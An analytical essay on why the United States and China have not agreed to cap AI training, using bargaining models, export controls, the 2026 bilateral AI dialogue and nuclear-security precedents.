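Even a technical threshold helps some parties more than others. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁶ calculations. A developer already at that level cannot scale up further, while one at a quarter of it can still grow fourfold. The limit also favours developers with more efficient methods, because they get more capability from the same number of calculations.

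Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a treaty with the same exemption would leave out many of the uses that rival governments fear most.

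An inspector who can confirm what a developer is training may also learn how the developer does it, a problem with inspection that Khrushchev described. A thief could carry away a model much more easily than a stockpile of plutonium. Governments might accept sealed devices that report only how much computing a chip has done, but they would have to trust whoever made the devices.

### A cap now or a cap later

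Suppose country A leads country B in AI by two years, and an unrestricted race is worth 0 to each. A cap on new capabilities would reduce the danger to both, which is worth 5 to each. If the cap starts now, it also preserves A's lead, which is worth 3 to A and −3 to B. If it starts in two years, when B expects to have caught up, there will be no lead to preserve, but both will have faced the danger in the meantime, so the cap will be worth only 4 to each.

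| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap now | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cap in two years | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| No cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, both prefer a cap on AI training to no cap, whether it starts now or later, but A wants it now and B wants it later. This dispute is distributive because even full inspection of chips and training runs would not help them choose a date.

Unlike in Fearon's war of attrition, the deals on offer here change while the parties wait. If B is catching up, waiting gradually turns the early cap into the later one, so B can get its preferred terms by prolonging the talks. If A's lead is growing, delay helps A, and B has the stronger reason to want a cap at once. A government's position on timing should therefore depend on both who is ahead and how it expects the gap to change.

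The early cap is worth 2 more in total than the later cap, so A can pay B to accept it. Any payment between 2 and 4 leaves both better off than they would be under the later cap. If A pays 3, each ends with 5.

The later cap also has an enforcement problem. Once B has caught up, it may see a chance to overtake A and break its promise to stop. Inspectors could report this, but they could not restore A's lead. This is Powell's problem of shifting power, and it gives A a reason to reject the later cap even if B is sincere today.

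Concern about relative gains also matters more here than it did for nuclear theft, because a lead in AI could become a military advantage. Under the early cap without a payment, the gap between the countries' payoffs is 6. By Grieco's formula, B values that deal at 2 − 6*k*, so it prefers no cap if *k* is greater than one third.

### Chips as a substitute for a treaty

Even without an agreement, A can also try to stop B from catching up. Suppose A refuses to sell B advanced chips, and this preserves A's lead while the race continues. The no-agreement outcome is then 3 for A and −3 for B. The early cap is still worth 10 in total, but because the chip controls have improved A's fallback and worsened B's, the Nash bargaining solution now gives A 8 and B 2, and A no longer has to compensate B.

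The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. In November 2026 it extended the rules to Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting abroad and another 7 per cent through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Fully enforcing the new rules would therefore threaten almost two fifths of China's advanced computing power.

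The rules also affect countries that have no leading AI developers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. These countries host data centres, so a future agreement on computing power would depend on their help, and they could ask for something in return.

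Donald Trump has suggested delaying sales of advanced AI chips to China instead of banning them permanently. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), he said the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If that became the general rule, China would keep getting better chips but would always be at least a generation behind. A Chinese government that wants to catch up would see little benefit in such an offer.

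The controls may also lose their value as a bargaining tool, because the United States will have little to offer by relaxing them once Chinese chips are good enough. News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that the controls have slowed work on some Chinese models, but that the Chinese company Alibaba is training its next main model on chips of its own design.

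### What governments and companies say they want

The American government's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and more exports of American AI to allies. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching.

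Trump has left room for a modest agreement. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

China's government presents itself as the champion of common rules. Its action plan of July 2025 gave the United Nations a central role and promised help for developing countries, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The plan set no limit on what developers may build. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. These positions fit a country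 that is behind in AI. It gains from rules made in a body where it has many supporters, and it has more to lose than the leader from an immediate limit on development.

The EU regulates what AI developers may sell in its market rather than seeking a worldwide halt at a given level of AI development. It is home to few of the leading developers, but many of them want to sell to its customers. Its members also have their own interests in the chip dispute, since the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a joint statement in which the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers supported a UN role in governing military AI. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, saying the Netherlands should decide for itself what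 it exports.

Most developing countries have no frontier developers to restrain, so a cap would do them little direct harm, and they worry more about being shut out. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, which is also to discuss help with skills, data and computing power, known among UN diplomats as capacity-building. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a $3 billion fund for this help. That month the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

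The UN talks on AI resemble those over the IAEA's budget, in which developing countries feared that spending on security would reduce the help they had joined to get. However, governments without advanced AI have less to bargain with than Indonesia, which had flu samples to offer. They can offer political support and sites for data centres, but the leading developers do not need their permission to train a stronger model.

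Some AI company leaders have asked for a slower pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but it could not take the other two steps alone.

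Amodei had argued in January 2025 for strict controls on chip sales to China to keep democracies ahead. A slower pace combined with those controls would help preserve the American lead, much like the early cap in the example. His concern about safety can still be sincere, but Chinese officials could share it and still reject the terms.

Calls for restraint have also come from other laboratories. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they were, VOA reports. He wanted researchers to depart from the "default path", but his appeal leaves open who should slow down and by how much. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These measures would bind American companies first, so an opponent could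 ask what China would do in the meantime.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and held the first round in September. The Chinese Commerce Ministry confirmed that this round was part of the two countries' trade negotiations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). This arrangement makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on chips, minerals or tariffs, but a quarrel over any of those could interrupt the AI talks.

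Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which describe the same two commitments but differ in small ways, including what they call the technology and whether the next exchange would take place "by" or "in" November.

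A channel for warning each other about AI incidents is one of the easier things for governments to agree on. If an American system attacks a Chinese network by accident, a quick warning could keep Chinese officials from treating it as a deliberate attack, which benefits both governments. But the government sending the warning has to admit a failure and may reveal what its system can do. It might therefore stay silent if it expects nobody to trace the incident to it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the United States and China had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

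Before the Shenzhen summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri likewise proposed that their dialogue next consider what developers must do before releasing a system. Common tests could be a useful compromise because each government could supervise its own companies without opening its data centres to the other, although the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as passing.

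On 20 November, after the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI and that no AI should carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that none of the written statements from the meeting mention this understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

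Nobody has explained what counts as human involvement under the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. A commander could approve a list of a hundred targets once or confirm each strike separately, and approving the list would allow much more automation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces wanted AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. An army that removed the human step might gain speed, and outsiders could not easily tell that it had broken the agreement.

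Officials set the next round of the China-US dialogue on AI for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No result had become public by early December. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls.

China's Commerce Ministry said the November U.S. chip rules broke an understanding between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But a few days later it extended its suspension of curbs on minerals that American manufacturers need, including gallium. China kept the option of retaliating and waited to see how strictly the Americans would enforce the rules. Each side used access to something the other wanted as leverage, but neither publicly offered it in exchange for a limit on AI development.

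### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

In the cap example, A could persuade B to accept an early start by paying it 3. Proposals to share the benefits of AI offer several ways to make such payments. In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished between sharing the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money made from AI.

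The form of compensation that a leading country offers a follower for accepting a cap on AI training affects compliance. If the leader provides chips, the follower can use them to train the systems that the cap forbids. If the leader provides access to its models over the internet, the follower gets medical or scientific help but cannot easily copy the models, and the leader can cut off access if the follower cheats. But the leader can also cut it off for any other reason, after the follower has fallen further behind. The follower wants compensation that the leader cannot take back, while the leader wants to be able to withhold it as a penalty. Money paid in instalments through a third party would meet both concerns better than chips or access.

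The main objection to sharing AI is that it spreads the danger. A model that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its computer network may also help a criminal attack it. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because of their use in cyberattacks, and argued that America's best defence is for its laboratories to stay ahead. China has proposed its own export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to A News. Both governments thus see some capabilities as unsafe to spread. They have a common interest in restricting sales of those capabilities, but a promise to share everything is implausible.

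The objection is strongest against giving away unrestricted copies of powerful models, which nobody can take back. It is much weaker against sharing money or a diagnostic service that runs on the leader's computers. Developing countries that want to build their own systems may find such services inadequate because these countries would still depend on the provider. That dispute is about who controls the technology as well as how large the benefit is.

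Critch's proposal for a jointly owned system shows how two governments might share benefits even when they disagree about the future. Suppose the system starts by giving their interests equal weight, then shifts weight towards the government whose beliefs predict events better. Government A puts the chance of some event at 80 per cent, and government B puts it at 40 per cent. If the event happens, A's weight rises to two thirds. If it doesn't, A's weight falls to one quarter. Based on its own beliefs, each government expects its own weight to average about 58 per cent, so both should find the arrangement easier to accept than a fixed equal split.

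Critch's rule is a way for governments to write a better contract, but it requires that they know each other's beliefs and can trust the machine to follow the rule. The government that turned out to be wrong would also want to renegotiate, so the contract would have to remain binding after the outcome was known.

### Why there is no agreement on limits

One explanation for the lack of a cap is that each government would accept one but does not trust the other to keep it. This is plausible because compliance would be hard to verify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China despite US efforts to stop it. A treaty based on computing power would have to track the same kind of equipment.

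If mistrust were the only obstacle, we would expect both governments to work hard on ways to verify a limit, as Fearon suggested for cases where leaders know they are missing large gains. Officials' public accounts of the 2026 dialogue instead concern testing methods and warnings. The governments may not have raised verification because they regard it as hopeless, but it is at least as likely that they had not decided that they wanted a limit.

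Governments would still be tempted to cheat even if they trusted each other more. One that secretly trained a stronger system while its rival paused might gain an advantage that later retaliation could not undo. Smuggling in violation of American export controls shows how hard such a treaty would be to enforce, but it is poor evidence that China would break one, because China never agreed to those controls.

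The American position fits a Deadlock better than either of these explanations, at least for limits on capability. In the cap example, if A expects to win the race and values winning at 12, B cannot offer A enough to accept the early cap, because the cap is worth only 10 in total. Trump's claim that the winner of the AI race "wins" suggests this kind of reasoning. His view that the technology is almost completely good would also make a cap seem less valuable to him, since he sees fewer dangers to prevent.

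Trump's words could be a bluff to get better terms for a cap. Askell and colleagues noted that a developer far ahead has less reason to give up safety for speed, so if the American lead is as secure as Trump says, the United States could slow down a little and stay ahead. But the American government tightened chip controls just before a summit with Xi, which is more consistent with wanting to stay ahead than with bargaining.

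China's preferences are harder to judge. Xi risks little by calling for safety cooperation while the United States refuses a cap. Washington could find out more by offering a specific bargain, such as chip sales in return for limits that both sides can verify. If Beijing asked for more chips or a later start, the dispute would look distributive. If it refused any verified limit, even with inspections that protected its secrets, China too would probably prefer to race. American officials have not publicly made such an offer, perhaps because they would not want Beijing to accept it.

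These explanations can apply to different parts of the same relationship. The governments agreed quickly on an incident channel because it required neither to give up any capability. Their dispute over chips and minerals is partly distributive, since each has something the other wants and they have made temporary deals before. The evidence suggests that the American government's preferences on a cap fit Deadlock, though a serious accident or a shrinking lead could change them.

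### Where nuclear-material protection is a poor guide

Experience with nuclear material is useful for one part of AI policy, preventing theft. A thief who copies an AI model that is very good at hacking could endanger people in every country, and better security would not make the model less useful to its owner. Governments could share advice on protecting such models, as Americans and Russians did for plutonium, although they would again worry about revealing secrets.

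Limits on AI capability differ from nuclear security measures because they require countries to give up something they want. When Russia guarded its plutonium better, it kept all its weapons, and the United States became safer without losing ground to Russia. A country that stops training stronger AI systems gives up profits and military options, and a rival that continues training them benefits. Donors could often solve the nuclear security problem by paying for guards and fences. Compensating a country for limiting AI is harder because nobody knows how to price the loss of a technology that may determine which country is stronger in ten years.

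Removing highly enriched uranium worked partly because governments could replace it with fuel that ran the same reactors. AI developers have no such substitute if the ability that makes a system dangerous also makes it valuable. A country could also restart an AI training project more easily than it could recover uranium it had shipped abroad, because it would still have its engineers, their knowledge and probably its chips.

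The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for an AI agreement, since it too would have imposed limits while one country was ahead. But its inspectors could have looked for mines and large uranium plants, whereas a data centre that trains a forbidden AI system may look the same from outside as one that runs a search engine. The owner can also switch between the two uses without moving any chips.
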